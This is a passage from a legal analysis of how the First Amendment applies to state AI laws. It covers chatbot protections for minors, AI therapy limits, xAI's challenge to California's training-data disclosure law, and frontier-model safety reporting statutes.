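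Read literally, SB 243 could cover a summary of *Hamlet* or an answer about suicide rates. A court could avoid this by limiting the law to content that promotes self-harm. Adam's Law describes the problem for children in those terms. Companies also write their own protocols, so they can allow content about literature and research. A requirement to block every mention of suicide would be much harder to defend.

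### How far a state can protect minors

States have the most power over sexual material. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld a lunch counter owner's conviction for selling "girlie" magazines to a 16-year-old, although adults could legally buy them. A state may therefore treat some material as obscene for minors only. SB 243's limits on sexual images for known minors mostly fit within that power, although a few such images might have serious artistic or educational value for an older teenager.

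Children have First Amendment rights to most other speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court ruled 7–2 against California's ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors. Justice Scalia wrote for five justices that the state has no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". He refused to extend *Ginsberg* from sex to violence and applied strict scrutiny, which the law failed.

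California also argued that video games are different because players take part in the action. Scalia replied that readers of choose-your-own-adventure books do too. Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, would have struck the law down only for vagueness, and he warned that playing a game might be a very different experience from reading. Alito's point is stronger for a companion chatbot, which responds to one child and can keep up an apparent friendship for months. A state would still have to prove that this causes harm, and the stories of individual children might not be enough.

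Under *Brown*, some items on Adam's Law's list would be much more likely than others to survive a First Amendment challenge. Obscene material has no protection. A chatbot's claim to be human is a false statement about a product, which a state can restrict as misleading if the speech is commercial. But whether an AI could be conscious is disputed, and the law forbids claims on only one side, which a developer could call viewpoint discrimination. California would probably answer that it is regulating what a product tells children about itself, not general discussion of machine consciousness.

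The ban on simulated romance is also hard to classify. A 15-year-old may buy a romance novel, so a state could not easily ban an interactive one for its theme alone. California's better argument is that the harm comes from a product that behaves as if it loves a lonely child, whatever the story. The problem with the rule on flattery is simpler, which is that developers may not know how much praise is "disproportionate to the context".

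The time limits in Adam's Law apply regardless of what a child and a chatbot discuss, so a court might consider them content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny. Parents can relax the limits, which partly answers Scalia's objection that the video game law also covered children whose parents did not mind the games. But he also doubted that a state could require a parent's permission before a child receives protected speech, and a child with no linked parent account cannot change the limits. Meta, TikTok and Google have filed a related challenge to California's new ban on personalized feeds and certain other features for children under 16, according to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*.

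### Why *Paxton* does not settle age checks for chatbots

Companies that run general chatbots may find the age rules more burdensome than the list. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court upheld, 6–3, Texas's age checks for websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Justice Thomas reasoned that checking ages is an ordinary way to enforce a valid limit on what children may see. Justice Kagan, dissenting, would have applied strict scrutiny because the law also burdened adults' access to speech that was legal for them.

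Thomas's reasoning applies only when the age check enforces a valid ban on minors' access. A state could therefore use *Paxton* to justify an age check for a chatbot that mainly produces pornography, but not for all chatbot conversations, because children have a right to discuss homework, religion or politics with a chatbot, if such conversations are speech at all.

Courts may still extend the decision. The Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio in June 2026 in a case about minors' use of social media. Masnick (in Masnick and Gellis 2026, *netchoice*) described the ruling as part of a spread of age verification that he had predicted after *Paxton*.

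California lets companies that don't know a user's age apply the child protections to everyone instead of turning that user away, but adults would then get a chatbot with time limits and no romantic role-play. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the Supreme Court struck down a law that limited adults to reading what was fit for children. California would answer that companies can avoid restricting adults by checking ages, so the outcome may depend on how burdensome the checks are.

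Checking a user's age may be easy for apps, because another California law requires operating systems to collect the user's age at setup and pass an age range to apps. It is harder for a chatbot in a web browser. Eichen and Leong expect companies to follow California's proposed social media rules, which accept face scans and government identification but not a user's own statement of age. Colorado's 2026 chatbot law goes further in one respect by requiring age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. New York regulated companion chatbots before California did, with similar safety and transparency rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025).

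### AI therapy after *Chiles*

Adam's Law also prohibits companion chatbots from diagnosing or treating a child's physical or mental health, unless the chatbot is a federally regulated medical device. Several states have addressed AI therapy more generally. In 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Nevada barred companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care, and Utah relied largely on disclosure requirements.

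*Chiles v. Salazar*, decided 8–1 on March 31, 2026, makes it difficult for a state to defend such a law by arguing that therapy is treatment rather than speech when the treatment consists entirely of talk, a condition that *The Counselor Will See You Now—And So Will the First Amendment* emphasizes. The Court held that Colorado's conversion therapy ban was subject to strict scrutiny in Kaley Chiles's case and sent the case back to the lower courts. SCOTUSblog read the opinion as a strong hint that the ban would fail.

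The Court objected mainly that Colorado had discriminated by viewpoint. Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court’s Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026) quotes Justice Gorsuch's statement that a state may not "enforce orthodoxy in thought or speech". Most limits on AI therapy do not discriminate by viewpoint. Illinois's law, for example, applies whether a chatbot encourages a patient to leave a marriage or to stay in it. The law may still be content-based, because someone has to look at a conversation to decide whether it is therapy.

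Illinois's best defense is probably licensing. States have long decided who may practice medicine or psychology, and licensing rules do not favor any opinion, but courts do not always accept that defense when the practice consists of advice. In *Hines v. Pardlo* (2024), the Fifth Circuit ruled for Ronald Hines, a retired veterinarian whom Texas had stopped from advising pet owners by email without examining their animals. The court held that the rule regulated his speech and failed even intermediate scrutiny. But Hines was a trained professional, and a state has a stronger reason to worry about a chatbot that has no license and cannot see the patient.

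Nevada's approach is legally safer because it targets what a company claims about its product, and a state may ban misleading commercial speech. California's rule for children falls between the two. If a child describes weeks of sadness and asks what is wrong, a chatbot could give a diagnosis, which the rule forbids, or general information about depression and a suggestion to see a doctor. A court could more easily uphold the rule if the rule clearly allowed the second response. Adam's Law protects age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying and "other unsafe circumstances", but that exception does not mention illness.

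### State suits under consumer protection law

States can also apply consumer protection laws that predate chatbots. On June 1, 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court in Highlands County (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Uthmeier called the case the first state-led suit against OpenAI and accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. Within two weeks, OpenAI was cooperating with an investigation by a coalition of state attorneys general, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). A company spokesperson said OpenAI took the attorneys general's concerns seriously and intended to engage constructively with them.

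Kentucky has also sued over AI chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes the state's complaint as a template that other states could adapt under their existing consumer protection statutes, privacy laws and rules for products used by children.

The First Amendment affects some parts of Florida's suit differently from others. According to EPIC, the state wants an order to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. If OpenAI made false safety claims to sell ChatGPT, those claims would be misleading commercial speech, which has no protection under the first step of the *Central Hudson* test. That part of the suit would not depend on whether ChatGPT's outputs are speech.

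OpenAI could argue that some of its safety statements were part of a public debate about AI, not advertising. Nike made a similar argument when a Californian sued it for allegedly lying about conditions in its overseas factories. The California Supreme Court ruled against Nike 4–3 in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), holding that its statements were commercial speech because they were factual claims about its own business, aimed at customers. That ruling does not bind a Florida court. Altman's predictions about the future of AI also look less like advertising than a web page for parents does.

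Florida also asks the court to declare ChatGPT's sale and distribution a public nuisance and to find that OpenAI breached its duty of care to consumers. Those claims come closer to regulating outputs, at least where the alleged harm comes from something a user read. OpenAI has already raised a First Amendment defense in the suit over the Florida State University shooting and could raise it against a state. Florida could reply, as Garcia did, that it is challenging the product's design. That reply would work better for claims about missing age checks and ignored safety warnings than for claims about bad medical advice, because a court cannot evaluate the advice without reading the output.

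Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects the Florida suit to serve as a model for other plaintiffs and to show lawmakers which problems they might address by statute, whether or not the state wins. But if a legislature turns the suit's allegations into a list of forbidden outputs, it will give up an advantage of consumer law, which applies to products of all kinds and does not single out speech by its subject.

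## Facts about training data: xAI v. Bonta

California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. It does not restrict what data they use or what their models may output. xAI sued California Attorney General Rob Bonta in the Central District of California on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. The case, *X.AI v. Bonta*, is now before the Ninth Circuit. It is the main test so far of whether a state can make AI companies publish facts about their products that they would rather keep private.

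### What developers must publish

AB 2013 applies to anyone who builds a generative AI system that Californians can use, or who substantially modifies one, even if the system is free. It has no size threshold, so it covers small companies as well as frontier developers, and it reaches back to systems released since January 1, 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website. The summary must cover at least twelve topics, which concern

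- where the data came from: the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected the data, and when it first used the datasets,
- what the datasets contain: the number and types of data points, and whether they include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, personal information or aggregate consumer information, and
- what the developer did with them: how the datasets further the system's purpose, whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them, and whether it used synthetic data, which a computer generates for training.

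The law exempts systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft in US airspace, and national security, military or defense systems available only to federal entities. It sets no penalty of its own. Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that the attorney general would probably enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law.

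The developers' summaries so far contain little detail. OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into a few broad sources, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It says it began collecting the data around 2018. xAI posted its summary the day after it sued, and also lists broad groups, including public internet data and third-party material. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, pointed out that an illustrator could not use such a summary to find out whether Grok had trained on a particular drawing. Sokhansanj described Anthropic's summary as high-level and general, though less so than OpenAI's.

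If California accepts summaries like these, xAI will struggle to show that the law forces it to reveal anything valuable. But the state would not rule out enforcing the law against xAI, so Judge Jesus Bernal held that xAI faced a credible threat of enforcement and had standing to sue, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

### Judge Bernal's order

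Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026, but he began with a rule that favors xAI. Because it dictates the content of speech, a law that makes a company tell the public something generally faces strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit, unless the speech is commercial. The rule comes from *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), in which the court rejected a free speech challenge to an Oregon law that makes drug manufacturers report information about their prices to a state agency, which publishes most of it. AB 2013 instead makes developers address the public directly, so the level of scrutiny depended on whether their summaries were commercial speech.

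To decide whether speech is commercial, courts often look at three factors from *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983): whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive. A training-data summary is not an advertisement, and xAI does not want to publish one. Bernal treated the factors as guidance rather than requirements and relied on a broader Ninth Circuit view that speech can be commercial if it informs people about an actual or potential transaction. He concluded that the summaries were probably commercial speech because people could use them to choose between AI models.

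xAI argued that California really wanted to expose, and so discourage, data that the state considers biased. It quoted a phrase about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", but Bernal found that the phrase came from a labor group that supported the bill. He gave the example of a customer who wants to know whether a model trained on certain medical data, which has nothing to do with politics. He also accepted that some people would use the summaries to avoid models they consider politically biased, and thought consumers could take that into account if they wished.

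However, both the labor group and a state Senate committee mentioned bias. The committee's analysis, quoted by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), listed identifying and mitigating biases among the benefits of disclosure. The nonprofit, which supports California in the appeal, replies that bias is often a technical fault. For example, a traffic model trained only on weekday commutes will predict weekend traffic badly. This is true of many kinds of bias, but not all. Bernal's conclusion does not depend on this argument, because hoping that customers will notice a bias is different from ordering a developer to remove it.

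xAI also cited the exemptions as evidence that the law discriminates by content. Sokhansanj considers this argument weak, since the exemptions depend on a system's purpose. A military model and Grok could give identical answers about immigration, and only Grok's developer would have to publish a summary. The exemptions therefore do not favor any opinion. They also fit the aim of informing consumers, who do not shop for military models.

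Bernal found that the speech was commercial, so he had to choose between *Zauderer* review and the *Central Hudson* test. He was inclined to think the summaries met *Zauderer*'s requirements of being factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome. But he noted that the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, and AB 2013 applies even to companies that do not advertise. He chose *Central Hudson*, which is harder for the state to satisfy.

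xAI doubted that the information had any value to consumers. Bernal answered that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use it, as quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy. But he could not yet tell how useful the summaries were, or whether a shorter list of topics would do, which is why he gave xAI only a "distinct possibility" of winning.

He also warned that "consumer curiosity" alone is generally not a substantial interest. That idea goes back to *International Dairy Foods v. Amestoy* (1996), which concerned a Vermont law requiring labels on milk from cows treated with a growth hormone. Vermont argued only that shoppers wanted to know, and did not claim that the milk was unsafe. The Second Circuit blocked the law, reasoning that if consumer curiosity were enough, states could demand endless information about how companies make things. Five years later, the same court upheld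 Vermont's labels on products containing mercury because the state had an interest in keeping mercury out of the environment. California also needs an interest that goes beyond curiosity, and Bernal thought one might emerge as the case proceeded.

xAI's other two claims also failed at this stage. Bernal rejected its claim that the law takes trade secrets without compensation because it had described the industry's secrets in general terms without identifying its own. He rejected its vagueness claim because the law lists the required topics and xAI's own complaint used words such as "dataset" with ease.

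### The appeal

xAI called the order "flawed from top to bottom" in its opening brief, as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. Its main argument is that strict scrutiny should apply. It had developed much the same theory two months earlier in xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which asked the Supreme Court to review the drug-pricing decision. The reasoning runs as follows:

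- The First Amendment protects silence as well as speech, including silence about facts, and it protects companies as well as people.
- Commercial speech is only speech that "does no more than propose a commercial transaction", such as an advertisement.
- A company that says nothing about its training data is not proposing a transaction, so an order to publish a summary creates new speech and does not regulate existing commercial speech.
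- The order therefore faces strict scrutiny, like most other orders to speak.

The third step is the weakest. A drug company might prefer to say nothing about side effects, which is why a law requires the warning. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology made this point and also accused xAI of quoting selectively in the second step. In the passage xAI quotes, from *United States v. United Foods* (2001), the Supreme Court wrote that commercial speech is "usually defined" the way xAI defines it.

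xAI has a better point about limits. If any fact about a product counts as commercial speech because somebody might find it useful, a state could ask for almost anything. xAI suggested that consumers would also like to know how Rolex chooses who gets to buy a coveted watch and how many hours junior bankers at Goldman Sachs work. The banker example is easy to distinguish, because it concerns the company's staff and not something it sells. The watch example is harder, since it concerns the terms of a sale.

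California's brief describes the summaries as "classic commercial speech" that helps consumers decide which model to use, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state also argues that the summaries help people identify the sources of a system's biases or limitations. That is a practical reason to want the information, but it also gives some support to xAI's claim that bias was always part of the law's purpose. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reported that California asked for the more lenient test.

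Two briefs from outside groups support the state. The Knight Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends speakers against the government, argues for a relaxed standard for laws that help the public get accurate information about commercial products. It argues that AB 2013 meets this standard and that xAI has not shown an undue burden, according to the institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, writing with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the summary to an ingredient label. Its lawyers noted that xAI made the same comparison at the February hearing while arguing that its data was a trade secret.

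The group also points to interests beyond curiosity. A financial adviser may need to know whether a model has absorbed confidential information. A business may worry about liability for copyright infringement, and parents may want to know whether a developer used datasets known to contain child sexual abuse material. However, a high-level summary cannot meet some of these needs. For example, a parent who reads that the data came from the public internet learns very little about what was in it.

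One of xAI's narrower arguments could matter even if the Ninth Circuit agrees with Bernal about commercial speech. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI says that California asserted no interest before him except consumer curiosity, and that he denied the injunction by speculating about what the state might someday prove. Under *Central Hudson*, the state has the burden of justifying its law. In the 2004 case about filtering software, the Supreme Court placed the same burden on the government at the preliminary injunction stage, and held that the challengers were likely to win unless the government met it. Bernal found too little evidence to decide whether AB 2013 went further than necessary, yet he counted the lack of evidence against xAI. California can respond that the Court lets states rely partly on common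 sense in commercial speech cases, and that it takes little evidence to show that some buyers care what a model learned from. This response supports the usefulness of the disclosures better than it supports the need for all twelve topics.

Judges Rawlinson, Smith and Forrest heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to Popular AI, which cited a Reuters report. The appeals court had not published a decision as of November 28. Bernal has paused the case in his court during the appeal, but developers must still publish their summaries.

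### Whether *Zauderer* covers more than deception

Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, offered in a newspaper advertisement to represent women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to mention the costs. It reasoned that the First Amendment protects commercial speech mainly because the information is valuable to consumers, so an advertiser has only a "minimal" interest in leaving a fact out.

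That reasoning supports two different rules. If states may require disclosures because consumers benefit from accurate facts, a state should be able to require facts about any product, even if the seller has misled no one. If Ohio could require the disclosure only because it was a milder remedy than banning a misleading advertisement outright, the rule covers only disclosures that prevent deception.

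The Supreme Court's later cases give xAI some support for the narrower rule. In *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States* (2010), the Court applied *Zauderer* to advertisements for bankruptcy services and stressed that the advertisements were inherently misleading. In *United Foods*, it refused to use *Zauderer* to justify making mushroom growers pay for generic mushroom advertising. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately in *Milavetz* that he would be willing to reexamine *Zauderer*.

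The Ninth Circuit adopted the broader rule in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the case about warnings in phone shops, holding that *Zauderer* applies even when a disclosure is not meant to prevent deception. Several other appeals courts agree, and Sokhansanj and Arnold describe xAI's reading as a minority position. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology adds that the Supreme Court cited *Zauderer* in *Moody v. NetChoice* when it told lower courts how to review the platforms' duty to explain their content decisions, even though those decisions were not misleading advertisements. But the Court was not deciding in *Moody* how far *Zauderer* extends.

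District judges and three-judge Ninth Circuit panels normally have to follow the circuit's earlier decisions, so California has most reason to attack Bernal's choice of the stricter test. Those decisions did leave him some room to choose it. Berkeley's warning accompanied a sale in a shop, while AB 2013's summary can stand alone on a website, and the drug-pricing decision upheld Oregon's law under the stricter test without deciding which test applied. But xAI probably needs the full Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court to adopt its narrow reading of *Zauderer*.

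The Supreme Court may soon consider the question. On June 22, 2026, it asked the federal government whether it should hear the drug companies' appeal, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. The Court makes this kind of request about a dozen times a term (Morgan 2026, *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*). If the justices rejected the Ninth Circuit's broad definition of commercial speech, Bernal's order would lose much of its support. They might instead rule only on the drug companies' trade-secret claim and leave the free speech question undecided. The Court recently declined to hear a case about graphic warnings on cigarette packs, which would have given it another chance to narrow *Zauderer*.

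Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested a middle position as an appeals judge in *American Meat Institute v. USDA* (2014), when he voted to uphold labels showing the country where meat came from. He relied on the government's long history of requiring origin labels to support American producers. He did not think consumers' wish for information was enough, since some might also want to know the politics of a company's owners. AB 2013 would be harder to defend on historical grounds because there is no similar history of requiring disclosures about training data. California would have to argue that the summary it requires is a new kind of ingredient list.

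### What *NIFLA* did to "uncontroversial"

Even under the broader rule, *Zauderer* covers only "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures. The requirement that a disclosure be uncontroversial rarely mattered until *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018), a case about crisis pregnancy centers, which try to dissuade women from having abortions. California required licensed centers to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, with a phone number.

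The Supreme Court ruled against California 5–4. Thomas's majority opinion declined to apply *Zauderer* because the notice concerned services that the state provided rather than the centers' own, and because its subject was abortion, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The Court also blocked a separate requirement that unlicensed centers disclose in their advertisements that they were unlicensed. That disclosure was factual and about the centers themselves, but California had not shown a real need for it. In Los Angeles County it might have had to appear in as many as 13 languages, and it could overwhelm the message of a short advertisement.

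*NIFLA* did not explain what makes a fact controversial. A true statement could be controversial because people disagree about the subject, because experts dispute the statement, or because having to make it forces a company to undermine its own message. Lawyers worried that the decision would threaten ordinary product labels. The majority wrote that it did not question long-accepted health and safety warnings, "or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products". xAI cited this passage in its Supreme Court brief as possibly protecting health and safety warnings, but omitted the quoted words, which help California.

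The Ninth Circuit has since applied *NIFLA* to three product warnings, with different results.

The phone industry challenged Berkeley's notice about carrying phones in pockets and disputed that doing so was dangerous. A divided panel held that each sentence was literally true and that the notice did not make shops "take sides in a heated political controversy". Federal regulators already required manufacturers to give similar information, so the industry could not easily call the facts disputed.

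Frying, roasting or baking starchy foods such as potatoes produces a chemical called acrylamide. California law requires warnings about chemicals "known" to the state to cause cancer. A business group challenged the requirement for acrylamide in food, and in 2022 the court upheld a preliminary injunction against new lawsuits to enforce it. Studies had linked acrylamide to cancer in animals, but scientists disagreed about whether eating it causes cancer in people, so the warning was probably controversial. It was probably also misleading, because the statute gave "known" a technical meaning that ordinary shoppers would not recognize.

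An international cancer agency classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic in 2015, but the US Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators disagreed. California offered a version of its cancer warning that described both sides. In 2023 a divided panel rejected it because a cancer warning on the product still suggested that it was dangerous, which the manufacturer denied. The court then applied *Central Hudson*, and the warning failed that test.

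The phone and glyphosate decisions are hard to reconcile if a disclosure only has to be literally true. Berkeley's phone notice also implied a danger that the sellers denied. One difference is that Berkeley could cite federal exposure limits, whereas California had to choose which scientific conclusion to put on the label. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges are generally more suspicious of disclosures that make a product look harmful than of those that explain how it works.

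A training-data summary fits the second group. It does not warn of a danger, and the developer chooses the words and can add its own explanation. xAI seems to recognize this. According to Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, it dropped its argument that the required facts are controversial. It now relies on arguments about when *Zauderer* applies at all. Laws that require a company to assess a danger or explain its views on disputed content are much harder to defend. The Ninth Circuit has applied strict scrutiny to two such laws, one on social media moderation and one on children's online safety.

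### One question under the three tests

AB 2013 asks whether a dataset includes personal information. Suppose xAI objects to answering that question alone.

xAI would almost certainly lose under *Zauderer*. Whether its training data includes personal information is a fact about its own product, and it relates to privacy, an interest that courts accept. Answering is a small burden for a company that already tracks its data, and a "yes" reveals no trade secret. The one complication is the definition of personal information, which AB 2013 borrows from California's main privacy law and which excludes much publicly available information. A developer that trained only on public posts might be able to answer "no", although its model had learned from many people's writing about their own lives. That answer could mislead readers, much like the word "known" in the acrylamide warning. But the developer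 can add a sentence explaining the definition, while a food company had much less control over the state's warning.

*Central Hudson* requires more proof. Privacy is a substantial interest, and it is hard to think of a less extensive requirement than a yes-or-no question, but California must also show that the answer directly helps to protect privacy. The answer would help a hospital choose a specialized model to sort medical records, because one supplier might have used patients' data and another might not. It would help much less with general chatbots if all their developers answered "yes". California would probably win with evidence from buyers like the hospital, and would be more likely to lose if it argued only that people like to know the answer.

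Under strict scrutiny, xAI would have the advantage. California would need to show that protecting privacy is a compelling interest here and that no less restrictive measure would work as well. xAI could point to the state's existing privacy law, which lets people ask many companies what personal information they hold and request its deletion. The state could reasonably reply that people won't know to ask a company unless they suspect it has their data. But a one-word disclosure would not tell people whether their own data was included. A court could easily find that it serves the interest too weakly to justify compelled speech.

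Other topics on the list are harder for California to defend. A developer must state the sources or owners of its datasets, and xAI says that even a partial account could show rivals what data to collect. The developer must also explain why it cleaned the data. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology calls this explanation uncontroversial, which is true if the developer removed duplicates or broken files. But a developer might remove text it considers hateful, or add text to correct what it sees as a political slant. Its explanation would then express an opinion about disputed speech. xAI would have a stronger First Amendment objection to that part of the summary than to the question about personal information.

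## Published safety plans and risk assessments: SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

AB 2013 mostly requires developers to disclose facts about their training data. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 go further by requiring the largest frontier developers to publish plans for preventing disasters and to summarize how dangerous they think their own models are. No court appears to have ruled on a free speech challenge to any of these three laws. In July 2026, Transformer warned that xAI's appeal over AB 2013 could undo them, but it mentioned no suit against the three laws directly. The best guides to how such a suit might go are three Ninth Circuit rulings on other California reporting laws. The latest, from November 2026, is about climate change.

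### What the three laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December, and New York then amended it to resemble SB 53, dropping a ban on releasing certain dangerous models. Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds.

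The laws cover developers that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and most of the duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Only a handful of models pass the computing threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The laws apply even to developers based outside the three states, as long as people there can use their models.

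The central term is "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon,
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight, or
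- escaping the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 is the only one of the three already in force. It requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how the developer tests models for dangerous capabilities, decides whether its safeguards are good enough, and protects unreleased models from theft. The developer must update the framework at least once a year and publish a justification for any material change. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The developer may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security.

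SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, to California's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must regularly send that office summaries of any assessments of the catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

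| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits a year later |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
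| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110–0 and the Senate passed it by 52–5. According to the law firm Akerman, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it. That support may help explain why the companies with the most direct interest have not sued, but a trade group or another developer still could.

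### Two rulings on reports that require opinions

California's AB 587 required large social media companies to report twice a year to the state attorney general, who would publish the reports. The companies had to say whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and how they dealt with each. The social network X sued.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that the reports on these categories probably violated the First Amendment. The court did not consider them commercial speech, although the state had defended them as a transparency measure about a company's own product. It objected that the law made each company "reveal its policy opinion about contentious issues" (quoted by Akerman). A company that had never treated "misinformation" as a category would have to explain its practices in the state's terms.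 The court applied strict scrutiny and suggested narrower options, such as requiring a company to disclose whether it moderates certain categories but not how it defines them. The ruling left in place a separate duty to post terms of service. California dropped the disputed reporting requirement in a 2025 settlement.

The law at issue in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) required a business to write a report on the risks to children, and a timed plan to reduce those risks, before offering a new online service that children were likely to use. One question the business had to answer, reproduced by FindLaw, was whether the product's design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content". The state would keep the reports confidential.

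The Ninth Circuit left the reporting requirement blocked. It held that forcing a business to give its opinion on harm to children compels speech, even if only the government reads the result. It also held that the plans would make companies censor for the state. The requirement failed strict scrutiny because California could have encouraged voluntary content filters or enforced existing criminal laws.

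In a passage that helps the states, the court wrote that requiring businesses to measure certain risks of their services and report them to the government might not be a problem in itself. It objected because the risk in that case was that children would see speech the state disfavored. SB 53 is concerned with deaths and property damage, so California could argue that the objection doesn't apply.

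The two rulings also show that a facial challenge can be easier against a reporting law than against a law on outputs. Every covered company had to answer the same questions, so the court did not have to work through many different applications, as *Moody v. NetChoice* may require in other cases. The same would be true of a challenge to SB 53.

### The climate ruling: Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez

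California passed two climate disclosure laws in 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. The Ninth Circuit estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

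Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that both laws compelled speech. A federal judge in Los Angeles refused to block either one, reasoning that they regulated commercial speech. On November 9, 2026, a Ninth Circuit panel reversed part of that ruling in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Mark Bennett dissented in part. The result depended on what companies had to say in each report.

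Scope 1 emissions come from sources a company owns or controls, such as furnaces and trucks. Scope 2 emissions come from producing the electricity, heat or cooling it buys. The Ninth Circuit majority held that reports on both were commercial speech because they gave facts about the company's own operations and mattered to people deciding where to invest. It compared them to "product warnings in capital markets", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). No company had to accept blame for its emissions or endorse the state's climate policy.

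The court then applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the more lenient *Zauderer* review was available. It accepted that California had substantial interests in giving investors accurate data and in reducing emissions. It also credited studies finding that mandatory reporting of this kind had cut emissions by about 7 to 8 percent. It rejected a third interest, stopping companies from making misleading claims, because the record did not show that companies discussing climate change routinely misled people.

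Scope 3 covers indirect emissions from suppliers, customers and others the company does not control. The majority thought this information was too remote from the company's own business to be commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), a company would have to collect the figures from its suppliers or estimate them from industry averages, and the court thought neither method was accurate enough to justify compelled reports when California could rely on voluntary reporting or make its own estimates. The state also had no evidence that Scope 3 reports reduce emissions.

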